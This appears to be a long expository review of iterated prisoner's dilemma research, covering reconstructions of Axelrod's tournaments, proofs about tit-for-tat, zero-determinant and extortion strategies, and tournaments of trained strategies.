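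TFT usually doesn't win these reconstructions. Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* reports three runs, each with five repetitions like the original, that differ only in their random numbers. William Stein and Amnon Rapoport's entry won one run, in which TFT came fourth. TFT won another, and Bernard Grofman's program won the third. *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on Knight's blog Un peu de math, used 500 repetitions and an earlier version of the library. Grofman's program came first and TFT came eighth.

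In all four runs, the same eight nice programs took the top eight places as in 1980, but in a different order each time. This shows that the order of the leading programs was fragile. DOWNING's influence on the original ranking suggests that a small change in how one low-ranked program behaves could reorder them. The runs can't show that Axelrod reported the wrong winner, because the programs may differ from the ones he used. Still, his finding that nice programs do better in this field is much more secure than his finding that TFT does best.

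### Changing the format and the criterion

Recalculating results from the published scores does not require the lost code. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the first tournament's table of scores to work out who would have won under other rules. They divided the 15 players into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 by their count. For each division, the highest scorer in each group advanced to a three-player final.

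| Program | Reached the final | Won the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Stein and Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% |

TFT reached the final more often than any other program but won only about a quarter of the finals it played, because programs that defect at the end of a match can narrowly outscore it. The programs by Tideman and Chieruzzi and by Stein and Rapoport cooperate with nice opponents through round 198 and then defect twice, which Axelrod's definition of niceness for the first tournament allowed. Against TFT, they score 5 points to 0 in round 199 and both players get 1 in round 200, so the match ends 600 to 595. Each program loses 4 points against its own copy, because both copies defect in the last two rounds. In a final against TFT and Nydegger's program, Stein and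 Rapoport's program therefore totals 1,796 points and the other two get 1,795 each.

Defecting near a known end therefore decides many of these finals, by a margin of one point. The second tournament's random match lengths removed that opportunity. Entrants would also have adapted to the new format. An entrant who expected to meet Tideman and Chieruzzi's program in a final could have started defecting in round 198, and others could have anticipated that and started even earlier. The recalculation is good evidence that TFT's first place depended on the format, but weak evidence that either of the two late defectors would have won a real two-stage tournament.

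Rapoport and colleagues also held a round robin among the eight nice programs alone. They report that Stein and Rapoport's entry won and that TFT tied for last with three others, but their printed scores put TFT in a five-way tie for third, one point ahead of Grofman's program. The discrepancy hardly matters, because nice programs score almost the same without less cooperative opponents. Only five points separate first place from last over eight matches.

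Changing the measure of success has a larger effect. If programs are ranked by matches won, TFT comes last, because it can't outscore any opponent. JOSS, which was 12th on points, comes first, with wins in 12 of its 14 matches against other programs. (The paper credits Scott Feld's program with 12 wins, but the printed scores give Feld's 10 and JOSS 12.) The rank correlation between points and wins is −0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and some noise, it is −0.45. That tournament allowed multiple entries, and a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that recognised one another and colluded to raise the score of one of them, which may have contributed to the negative correlation.

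Ranking by wins changes the game itself, though. A player who cares only about outscoring the opponent has no reason to cooperate, and always-defect can never lose a match. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both just draws, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma in the ordinary sense. Axelrod chose to reward points, and TFT's last place by wins doesn't count against it as a way of earning them.

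### Changing the payoffs

The conditions that define the prisoner's dilemma allow many payoffs other than 5, 3, 1 and 0. Rapoport and his co-authors suggest values of 200, 1, −1 and −200. With these payoffs, one unanswered defection would cancel the other player's gains from 200 rounds of cooperation. They conjecture that TFT might not win such a tournament, but they didn't run one.

Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies*, tested 17 sets of payoffs in fields that included every strategy of a given type, so nobody had to select the entrants. The simplest field contains every deterministic strategy that looks only at the opponent's last move. There are eight, because each strategy combines a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, with two options for each. Every strategy played all the others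 and a copy of itself. Kretz then removed those that scored below average, recalculated the scores among the rest, and repeated this until one remained or all the survivors were tied.

Always-defect had the highest score in the opening round robin with all 17 sets of payoffs. TFT went on to win the elimination tournament with eight of them, and always-defect won with the other nine, including Axelrod's. TFT won exactly when T − R was at most P − S, meaning that defecting gained no more against a cooperator than against a defector. With Axelrod's payoffs, these gains are 2 and 1. When strategies didn't play their own copies, TFT never won outright and tied for first with only two sets of payoffs.

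TFT does badly here because few of its opponents reward cooperation. Of the eight strategies, four ignore the opponent's moves after the first round, and two defect after the opponent cooperates and cooperate after it defects. Only TFT and suspicious tit-for-tat give an opponent a reason to cooperate. Reciprocal strategies like these make up a far larger share of the entries people submit to tournaments, which is part of why TFT did so well in Axelrod's. Kretz's complete set avoids the bias of human selection, but it gives equal weight to strategies that hardly anyone would choose.

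Drawing fields at random from the library is a compromise between the two. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, simulated 45,686 tournaments with between 3 and 195 strategies each. About a quarter were standard round robins, with no noise and a fixed number of rounds between 1 and 200. On a scale where 0 is first place and 1 is last, TFT's median rank in these was 0.34, or about 22nd in a field of 63. It did worse in the tournaments with noise or an uncertain end. The library still contains only strategies that people found worth writing or training. Knight estimates that there are around 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ possible strategies, so even these fields are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of what TFT could meet.

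## What can be proved about tit-for-tat and its rivals

TFT's rank in a tournament depends on who enters, but some facts about it hold whatever the opponent does. Most can be proved in a few lines of algebra. They show when cooperating with TFT is an opponent's best choice, how accidental defections affect TFT, and how far one player can control the other's score.

### The best reply to TFT

A player facing TFT needs to know only TFT's next move, which copies the player's own last move. If TFT is about to cooperate, the player can cooperate, which earns R and keeps TFT cooperating in the following round, or defect, which earns T and makes TFT defect in the following round. If TFT is about to defect, the player can defect, which earns P and keeps TFT defecting, or cooperate, which earns S and makes TFT cooperate in the following round.

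A player faces the same future every time one of these two situations comes up, so at least one best plan always makes the same choice in that situation. That leaves three plans to compare. The last three columns use Axelrod's payoffs.

| Plan against TFT | Total score | w = 0.2 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R/(1 − w) | 3.75 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Alternate, defecting first | (T + wS)/(1 − w²) | 5.21 | 7.81 | 26.3 |
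| Always defect | T + wP/(1 − w) | 5.25 | 6.5 | 14 |

Against tit-for-tat, cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when the continuation probability w is at least (T − R)/(T − P), and at least as well as alternating between defection and cooperation when w is at least (T − R)/(R − S). With T, R, P and S equal to 5, 3, 1 and 0, these thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so cooperating throughout is best once w reaches 2/3, which corresponds to an average match of only three rounds. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the best reply is to alternate, and below 1/4 it is always to defect.

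*Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) gives the general condition, which Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton published in 1981. The condition is that w must be at least equal to the larger of the two fractions. Two TFT players are then in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by switching strategies while the other stays with TFT.

Many machine-learning papers use payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S. Both fractions are then 1/2, because cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 2, whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call this a donation game, with a cost c = 1 and a benefit b = 2. TFT returns the 2 points a round later, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2w is at least 1. At w = 0.6, a learner that finds the best reply to TFT will cooperate throughout under these payoffs but alternate between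 defection and cooperation under Axelrod's, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Always-defect is also in equilibrium with itself. A single TFT player in a population of defectors earns 9 points a match at w = 0.9, while the defectors earn 10. But two TFT players who meet earn 30 each, so TFT players outscore the defectors if more than 1 in 21 of their matches are with each other.

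### Why a population of TFT players isn't stable

When both players use TFT, neither can gain by switching strategies, but either can switch to some others without losing anything. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, any rare newcomer does worse. TFT isn't evolutionarily stable, because always-cooperate does exactly as well in a population of TFT players.

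In a population of TFT and always-cooperate players, everyone always cooperates and earns 30 points a match at w = 0.9. Selection favors neither strategy, so always-cooperate can become more common by chance. A player who always defects earns 50 points against always-cooperate and 14 against TFT. Once always-cooperate makes up more than 4/9 of the population, defectors average more than 30 points and start to spread.

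García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion. They had proved two years earlier that no strategy resists all such invasions when matches are likely to last long enough. Always-defect is vulnerable too. Suspicious TFT defects throughout against always-defect and against itself, so it can replace always-defect by chance. Tit-for-two-tats then earns 27 points a match against suspicious TFT players, who earn only 10 against each other. The population is expected to keep moving between cooperation and defection, however sophisticated its members are.

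TFT can also lose ground when chance plays no part in the game. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argue that no strategy without randomisation is evolutionarily stable, and that this casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions. Brembs illustrates the argument with TFT, tit-for-two-tats and suspicious TFT. TFT and tit-for-two-tats behave identically when they meet, since neither defects first. Against suspicious TFT, which opens with a defection, TFT and its opponent take turns defecting, and TFT earns 23.7 points at w = 0.9. Tit-for-two-tats overlooks the opening defection and earns 27. If mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious TFT players, tit-for-two-tats will gradually replace TFT. Tit-for-two-tats has this advantage whenever w is above 2/3, the same threshold above which cooperating is the best reply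 to TFT.

The general proof shows that every pure strategy has a similar pair of invaders. One matches the resident strategy whenever the two meet, and the other gives the first invader an advantage over the resident. With Axelrod's payoffs, the proof works for any w above 1/3. In 1994, Jeffrey Lorberbaum extended it to strategies that randomise.

Mistakes can change this result because they reveal differences between strategies. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of error and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Always-defect meets this condition, but TFT doesn't. If w is above 2/3 and one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other would do best to keep cooperating, because the first player is about to copy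 its earlier cooperation, but TFT makes it retaliate.

None of these proofs shows how long cooperation lasts before it breaks down. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations whose members copy higher-scoring players and sometimes switch to a random strategy. The simulations included donation games where the giver loses almost as much by cooperating as the receiver gains. With 1,000 players, strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.5 and 5 percent, the population cooperated nearly all the time. Populations of 100 did much worse. They usually lost cooperation when reciprocating strategies drifted towards leniency, whereas mutation in the larger populations maintained a mix of strategies that slowed the drift. The proven instability may therefore matter little in a large and varied population.

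### Two TFT players who make mistakes

Suppose Ann and Bob both play TFT, and each makes the opposite of the intended move with a small probability e. Barring mistakes, Bob's move in round 2 copies Ann's in round 1, Ann's move in round 3 copies Bob's in round 2, and so on. Bob's first move starts a separate chain of the same kind. At each step in either chain, cooperation changes to defection with probability e, and defection changes to cooperation with the same probability, so in the long run half the moves in each chain are cooperative.

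The two chains don't affect each other, so each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of the rounds. The average score is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points instead of 3, the same as two players would get by tossing coins.

This long-run average is the same for any error rate above 0 and below 1, but players take longer to reach it when the rate is lower. With 1 percent noise, two TFT players average about 2.46 points over their first 200 rounds.

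### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat is (1, q) in the (p, q) notation, where q is its probability of forgiving a defection. The formulas in *Direct Reciprocity* imply that a (p, q) strategy cooperates with its own copy in q/(1 − p + q) of rounds, where p and q include the effect of mistakes. For tit-for-tat with error rate e, this is e/(2e), or one half. If generous tit-for-tat forgives one third of defections and the error rate is 1 percent, two copies cooperate in about 97 percent of rounds and average 2.97 points per round.

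More forgiveness repairs mistakes faster but also makes exploitation more rewarding. If generous TFT forgives a defection with probability q, an opponent who always defects in a long match earns qT + (1 − q)P a round. With Axelrod's payoffs, this exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation when q is above 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation becomes profitable at a lower q. The opponent earns T by defecting, then cooperates and earns R with probability q and S otherwise. The two rounds total 5 + 3q on average, which exceeds the 6 points from steady cooperation when q is above 1/3. Generous TFT can therefore safely forgive at most one defection in three. Brembs reports the general limit as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

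A theorem from 2026 identifies all the equilibria of this type in donation games. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, consider games in which each player's payoff is a sum of two parts, one for each player's move. They allow any finite number of moves and give no less weight to later rounds. In such games, some constant move is always among the best replies to a strategy that looks only at the opponent's last move. With just cooperation and defection, their conditions leave three families:

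| Behaviour with a copy of itself | Condition on (p, q) | With b = 2 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b | forgives at most half of defections |
| Defects | q = 0 and p ≤ c/b | returns at most half of cooperation |
| Mixes both | p − q = c/b | p exceeds q by exactly 1/2 |

TFT belongs to the cooperative family as long as it opens with cooperation, and so does every version of generous TFT up to the generosity limit. The equilibrium condition therefore gives no reason to prefer strict retaliation to a good deal of forgiveness. The theorem doesn't cover Axelrod's payoffs, for which T + S is 5 and R + P is 4. With those payoffs, alternating between cooperation and defection can earn more than always cooperating or always defecting.

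In 1992, Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund tested whether a population would evolve toward generosity. In the run that Brembs describes, they started with 99 random (p, q) strategies and added one close to TFT, (0.99, 0.01), all with equal shares. Strategies near always-defect grew first by exploiting the more forgiving ones. As the forgiving strategies disappeared, the TFT-like strategy, until then very rare, took over. It was needed to end the dominance of defectors, but a strategy close to generous TFT, which handled mistakes better, replaced it in the cooperative population that followed.

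### Win-stay, lose-shift

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. The strategy, which some authors call Pavlov, is (1, 0, 0, 1) in memory-one form. It cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover from a mistake within two rounds. If one accidentally defects, it earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The strategy also keeps always-cooperate from spreading by chance, because after accidentally defecting against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting.

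Nowak and Sigmund ran 40 simulations with memory-one strategies in 1993. Each began with a population that cooperated at random, and a new mutant arrived about every hundred generations. Brembs describes one run in which defectors dominated until a TFT-like strategy invaded after 92,000 generations. Generous TFT replaced it, still more forgiving strategies drifted in, and defection returned. TFT later invaded again, but a version of win-stay, lose-shift replaced it and was still in place after ten million generations. More than 80 percent of the runs ended with win-stay, lose-shift.

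Always-defect exploits win-stay, lose-shift in every second round. It averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. This tie is a coincidence of Axelrod's payoffs, and any discounting favours the defector because its 5 points come first. Payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 give the same result. In a donation game, win-stay, lose-shift is safe from always-defect only if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

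The strategy that took over in the run just described cooperated after mutual defection with probability 0.946, instead of 1 as in the pure form. This lowers a defector's average against it to about 2.95 points per round, below the 2.99 that each of two copies earns against the other. The success of win-stay, lose-shift in 1993 therefore depended on small adjustments and very long matches, so it is a less general replacement for TFT than one might conclude from the 80 percent figure.

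### Zero-determinant strategies

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson prove that a memory-one player can enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this, such as ZD-GTFT-2, are called zero-determinant (ZD) strategies because they set a determinant in the proof to zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give a more elementary proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012).

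A memory-one player cooperates with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ after CC, CD, DC and DD, respectively. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the expected change from the player's last move to its next one is p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃ or p₄, depending on the outcome of the last round. Over a match, these changes add up to the difference between the final and initial probabilities of cooperating, which can't be larger than 1. Their average therefore goes to zero as the match gets longer.

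Now suppose that the player chooses its probabilities so that the change after each of the four outcomes equals α × (own payoff) + β × (opponent's payoff) + γ. The average of this expression must also go to zero, so the two average scores satisfy αs₁ + βs₂ + γ = 0. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy, so the relation holds even if the opponent has a long memory, learns or changes its strategy in every round.

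For TFT, the fair example, the four changes are 0, −1, 1 and 0. Its payoff minus the opponent's is 0, −5, 5 and 0, or five times each change. The average difference must therefore be zero, so both players get the same long-run score.

Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, strengthens the general result. Earlier proofs for games without discounting assumed that average play eventually settles down, but it may not. For example, an opponent could alternate between blocks of cooperation and defection, each twice as long as the match up to that point. Ueda proves that the expected total deviation from the relation stays within a fixed bound however long the match lasts. For TFT, the bound on the difference between the scores is 5 points, the same as simple counting gave for a 200-round match.

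A more surprising ZD strategy is the equalizer, which fixes the opponent's long-run average score regardless of how the opponent plays. With Axelrod's payoffs, (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) holds that average to 2 points. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the equalizer cooperates two-thirds of the time, so the opponent averages 2. Against one who always defects, it cooperates a quarter of the time, so the opponent averages 5/4 + 3/4 = 2. A learner can't use its long-run score to find a better strategy against the equalizer, because every strategy earns the same. Press and Dyson show that a player can fix the opponent's average anywhere between P and R in this way, but can't fix its own.

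### Extortion

An extortioner makes cooperation the opponent's best reply but keeps the larger share of the gain above P, the payoff for mutual defection. In Press and Dyson's formulation, an extortioner with factor χ enforces s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P), where s₁ is its own score and s₂ is the opponent's. At χ = 3, it gains three points above P for each point the opponent gains.

To build such a strategy with Axelrod's payoffs, subtract 1 from each payoff. After CC, CD, DC and DD, the extortioner's own surplus is then 2, −1, 4 and 0, and the opponent's is 2, 4, −1 and 0. Subtracting three times the opponent's surplus from the extortioner's gives −4, −13, 7 and 0. The four changes must be proportional to these numbers and small enough to leave valid probabilities. Dividing by 26 gives −2/13, −1/2, 7/26 and 0, so the strategy is

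(11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 if it cooperated in the last round and 7/26 if it defected. In the long run, it cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. It averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 points per round, and the cooperator averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of three to one. The next table shows long-run averages against other opponents.

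| Opponent | Extortioner | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperates at random, half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| TFT | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 |
| Another copy of the extortioner | 1 | 1 |

Against an extortioner, a player who cares only about its own score does best to cooperate fully, even though the extortioner takes most of the gain. When the extortioner meets TFT, TFT forces equal scores while the extortioner forces a three-to-one split of the surplus. Both conditions can hold only when there is no surplus, so the two end up in mutual defection.

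Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner averages (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) points and the opponent averages (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). As χ grows, the extortioner's score approaches 13/3, but the opponent's falls towards 1, so the opponent gains almost nothing by cooperating. At χ = 1, both score 3 and there is no extortion. TFT is one strategy with χ = 1.

### Extortion and generosity in populations

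Extortioners that do well spread, and so meet each other more often. Hilbe and colleagues point out that any two extortioners hold each other to mutual defection, so extortioners do worse as they become more common. In donation games, TFT does at least as well as an extortioner, whether the opponent is TFT or an extortioner, and win-stay, lose-shift beats extortioners directly once the population has more than χ + 1 members.

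Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. If the only strategies are always-defect and win-stay, lose-shift, a population can get stuck in defection for a long time. Extortioners do as well as defectors there, so extortioners can replace defectors by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift then replaces the extortioners. TFT can help in the same way. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed all memory-one strategies, extortion did well only in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring a rival matters more than scoring highly.

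Generous ZD strategies do much better. They fix the ratio between the players' losses relative to R, instead of their gains over P, and the generous player takes the larger loss when the players fall short of full cooperation. ZD-GTFT-2, which won Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, always falls short of R by twice as much as its opponent. Against always-defect, for example, it averages 0.78 points and the defector 1.89, which are 2.22 and 1.11 below the R of 3. The defector would still score more by cooperating.

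*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) proves which ZD strategies can resist replacement in a population of N players. It calls a strategy robust if no single mutant has more than a 1/N chance of taking over, which is the chance it would have without selection. For donation games with weak selection, the robust ZD strategies are the generous ones whose opponents lose less than they do, but at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) times as much. In a population of 100, this minimum is about 0.51. The population may therefore become very forgiving, but not so forgiving that a player loses almost nothing by defecting.

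TFT is the limiting case in which both players lose the same amount, and it isn't robust. Two TFT players can score equally while both defect, whereas two generous ZD players always return to mutual cooperation. In simulations with all memory-one strategies, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust ZD strategies as they would have by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift also did well in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, but they found a strategy that selection favours over it.

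### Opponents that learn

The ZD relation holds against a learner, but it determines only the line on which the two scores lie, not where they fall on it. TFT and a learner both average 3 points a round if the learner comes to cooperate, but only 1 if it comes to defect.

Press and Dyson considered a simple learner that improves its score by repeatedly making small changes to its four probabilities. If it starts by always defecting against an extortioner, the only small change that can help is to cooperate more often after mutual defection. This always raises the learner's score with Axelrod's payoffs, but if P were above 2.5 it would lower the score, and the learner would never start to cooperate. In numerical experiments with χ = 5, every learner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. Press and Dyson had no proof that learners always end up cooperating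 fully.

An opponent who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy has a reason to refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores in the hope of a better split. People have less reason to do this against a program they know is fixed. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs outscored generous ones when matches were long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. This doesn't contradict the population results, because these programs never played each other.

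When two sides adapt to each other, the slower one can end up better off. Hilbe and colleagues simulated separate populations of hosts and the symbionts living with them. When both evolved at the same rate, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually evolved extortion and took more than 90 percent of the surplus because the symbionts had to adjust to them.

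That simulation is the closest any of this work comes to modeling two learners, and it isn't a proof. The best-reply thresholds assume that TFT never changes, and the ZD relation assumes that one player keeps the same four probabilities throughout. Most of the population models apply selection only after strategies have reached their long-run average payoffs. But two learning algorithms may both change their strategies within a few rounds, before either has learned how the other responds.

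## Tournaments with strategies that were trained in advance

The proofs about TFT don't show which strategy scores highest against a particular collection of opponents. A computer can search for that strategy by playing many candidates against those opponents and keeping the best. In the experiments described here, this search ends before the tournament begins, and the trained strategy then plays by fixed rules, as TFT does.

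### Axelrod's genetic algorithm

*The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) searched for strategies with a genetic algorithm, a method developed by the computer scientist John Holland that breeds candidate solutions over many generations. Each candidate strategy chooses its move based on the previous three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories, and a strategy needs a C or a D for each. Six more letters describe three imaginary rounds before the match, which the strategy uses to choose its first move. A string of 70 letters, or genes, therefore defines a complete strategy. TFT is one of these strings, with a C for the 32 histories in which the opponent has just cooperated and a D for the other 32. There are 2⁷⁰ strings, far too many to try one by one.

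Axelrod used eight programs from his second tournament as opponents. A weighted average of a strategy's scores against these eight accounts for 98 percent of the variance in scores against the whole field. Each run began with 20 random strings, each of which played 151 rounds against each of the eight programs. A string with an average score got one mating, a string one standard deviation above average got two, and a string one standard deviation below got none. Each mating produced two offspring that combined parts of both parents' strings, and occasionally a letter changed at random. A run lasted 50 generations, and Axelrod did 40 runs.

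Most runs produced strategies that made the same choice as TFT 95 percent of the time. They kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, retaliated against an unprovoked defection and went back to cooperating once the opponent did. Since the strings started out random, this is good evidence that TFT-like play suited these opponents, though many of their authors had written them with TFT in mind.

In 11 of the 40 runs, the typical strategy scored at least 450 points a match, well above TFT's 428. These strategies always defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, to see how the opponent would respond. They then exploited one of the eight opponents and established mutual cooperation with most of the others, though they lost some cooperation with two of them. None of the programs people had submitted could do this. A population that already played like TFT was unlikely to evolve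 this approach, because an opening defection loses points until the strategy also has rules for using the opponent's response.

Axelrod didn't conclude that these strategies were better than TFT. They had adapted to eight opponents in fixed proportions, and in his ecological simulation the exploited program would have become rarer until there was little left to gain from it. In ten other runs, the 20 strategies played one another instead. Cooperation fell at first, since few random strategies respond to cooperation and defecting is the best reply to an opponent that doesn't respond. After ten or twenty generations, some strategies began to reciprocate. They did well when they met each other, and cooperation recovered.

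### Training against a library of strategies

In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies of several designs against more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod-Python library. A finite state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and next state. In this design, TFT needs one state and grim trigger needs two. A hidden Markov model is similar, but it chooses its moves and next state at random, with trained probabilities. The neural networks choose each move using 17 inputs, such as the opponent's first two moves and total number of defections.

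The strategy EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 looks up each move in a table, using the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and its own last two. Suppose the opponent defected in round 1 and cooperated in round 2, and both players cooperated in rounds 49 and 50. In round 51, the strategy plays the move listed for an opening of DC, followed by CC for the opponent's recent moves and CC for its own. TFT would cooperate here, but a trained table can have D in this entry and C in the corresponding entry for opponents that opened with CC.

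The table has 64 entries, as many as Axelrod's strings had for their histories, but it uses the opponent's first two moves in place of the oldest of the three remembered rounds. Those two moves stay the same for the whole match, so from round 3 onwards they select one of four sets of 16 entries, and each set is in effect a separate strategy.

Harper and colleagues did most of the training with an evolutionary algorithm that had 40 candidates. By default, it kept the best ten in each generation and ran for 500 generations. They trained the Gambler strategies, which are lookup tables of probabilities instead of moves, with a particle swarm algorithm. This method moves a group of candidate settings through the space of possible probabilities, guided by the best settings found so far.

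The researchers then held a tournament with 176 strategies and matches of 200 rounds, a length the players didn't know. They repeated it 50,000 times, and did the same with 5 percent noise. The table gives average points per round, with ranks in brackets.

| Strategy | Type | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | Lookup table | 2.955 (1) | Not in top 15 |
| Evolved HMM 5 | Hidden Markov model | 2.954 (2) | 2.392 (6) |
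| Evolved FSM 16 | Finite state machine | 2.952 (3) | 2.375 (10) |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | Finite state machine trained with noise | 2.919 (5) | 2.515 (3) |
| PSO Gambler Mem1 | Trained memory-one strategy | 2.901 (10) | Not in top 15 |
| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 | Neural network trained with noise | 2.864 (11) | 2.534 (2) |
| DBS | Hand-written, designed for noise | 2.857 (12) | 2.573 (1) |
| Omega TFT | Hand-written variant of TFT | 2.841 (15) | 2.387 (8) |
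| TFT | Hand-written | Not in top 15 | Not in top 15 |

Without noise, trained strategies took the first eleven places, and TFT didn't win any of the tournament's 50,000 repetitions. With noise, the best lookup table dropped out of the top 15. It uses only two recent rounds, and an accidental defection can look deliberate when the record is that short.

Harper and colleagues conclude that complex strategies can do well, contrary to the usual lesson of Axelrod's tournaments. They are right, but training seems to matter more than complexity. PSO Gambler Mem1 remembers only the previous round, yet it beat every hand-written strategy and finished about 0.05 points per round behind the winner.

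### How the trained strategies outscore TFT

The rules that beat TFT in Axelrod's 1987 runs probed their opponents with early defections, but Harper and colleagues found that the leading strategies in the 2017 tournament never defect first. This may be because some of the opponents they trained against, like grim trigger, never forgive a defection. The leading strategies therefore cooperate with each other and with every other nice strategy, earning 3 points a round. TFT earns the same in those matches, so the trained strategies must gain their advantage against opponents that defect first.

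PSO Gambler Mem1 is the easiest one to understand. In memory-one notation it is approximately (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), where TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0). When it cooperates and the opponent defects, it cooperates again about half the time, so it gets out of many cycles of retaliation that would trap TFT. But when it defects and the opponent cooperates, it keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates, whereas TFT would return to cooperating after one round. If an opponent defects once and then cooperates unconditionally, the Gambler can therefore defect against it for the rest of the match.

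EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won an example tournament in Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, with 2.97 points a round. It defected while its opponent cooperated in 18.9 percent of rounds, and cooperated while its opponent defected in 6.6 percent. Because a lone defector scores 5 points, it averaged about 0.6 points a round more than its opponents did against it, whereas TFT can't outscore an opponent.

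The exploitation is selective, though. In the 2017 tournament, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 outscored only about 48 of its 175 opponents. Always-defect outscored about 162 but ranked far from the top on points. An opponent's opening moves seem to help identify which opponents to exploit, since lookup tables that included them generally did better than those that didn't.

### Recognising one's own kind

A strategy trained to score well in a tournament may not be the best at taking over a population or resisting takeover by another strategy. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, tested this with 164 strategies in a Moran process, which models a population of constant size. At each step, one player reproduces, with a chance proportional to its score against the others, and its offspring replaces a player picked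 at random. There is no mutation, so eventually all players use the same strategy. They simulated every pair of strategies in populations of 2 to 14.

They also trained three finite state machines, scoring each by its chance of taking over a population in which it started with half the places. Two of the three evolved a handshake, an opening sequence by which copies of a strategy recognise each other. Nobody programmed these handshakes, whereas the Southampton team of 2004 designed its signals deliberately. TF1 opens with CCD and then cooperates only if the opponent has done the same. TF2 opens with CD, and two copies play CDD before they settle into cooperation.

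When two TF1 players meet, the signal makes them defect together once, so each gets 598 points instead of 600 over 200 rounds. Outsiders lose far more, since Prober 4 was the only other strategy that ever established cooperation with TF1, and that took about 20 rounds. A lone TFT player in a population of TF1 players would face opponents that don't cooperate with it but earn almost 600 points from one another.

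Handshakes therefore protect a population well. In populations of 14, a single newcomer replaced TF1 only about 0.3 percent of the time on average. If selection had no effect, the figure would be 1 in 14, or 7 percent. Only Collective Strategy, which has a hand-written handshake, resisted invasion better. The best invaders were strategies trained to score well in tournaments. A single Evolved FSM 16 took over about 21 percent of the time, but it wasn't among the 16 strategies that best resisted invasion. TFT wasn't in the top 16 for either invading or resisting invasion.

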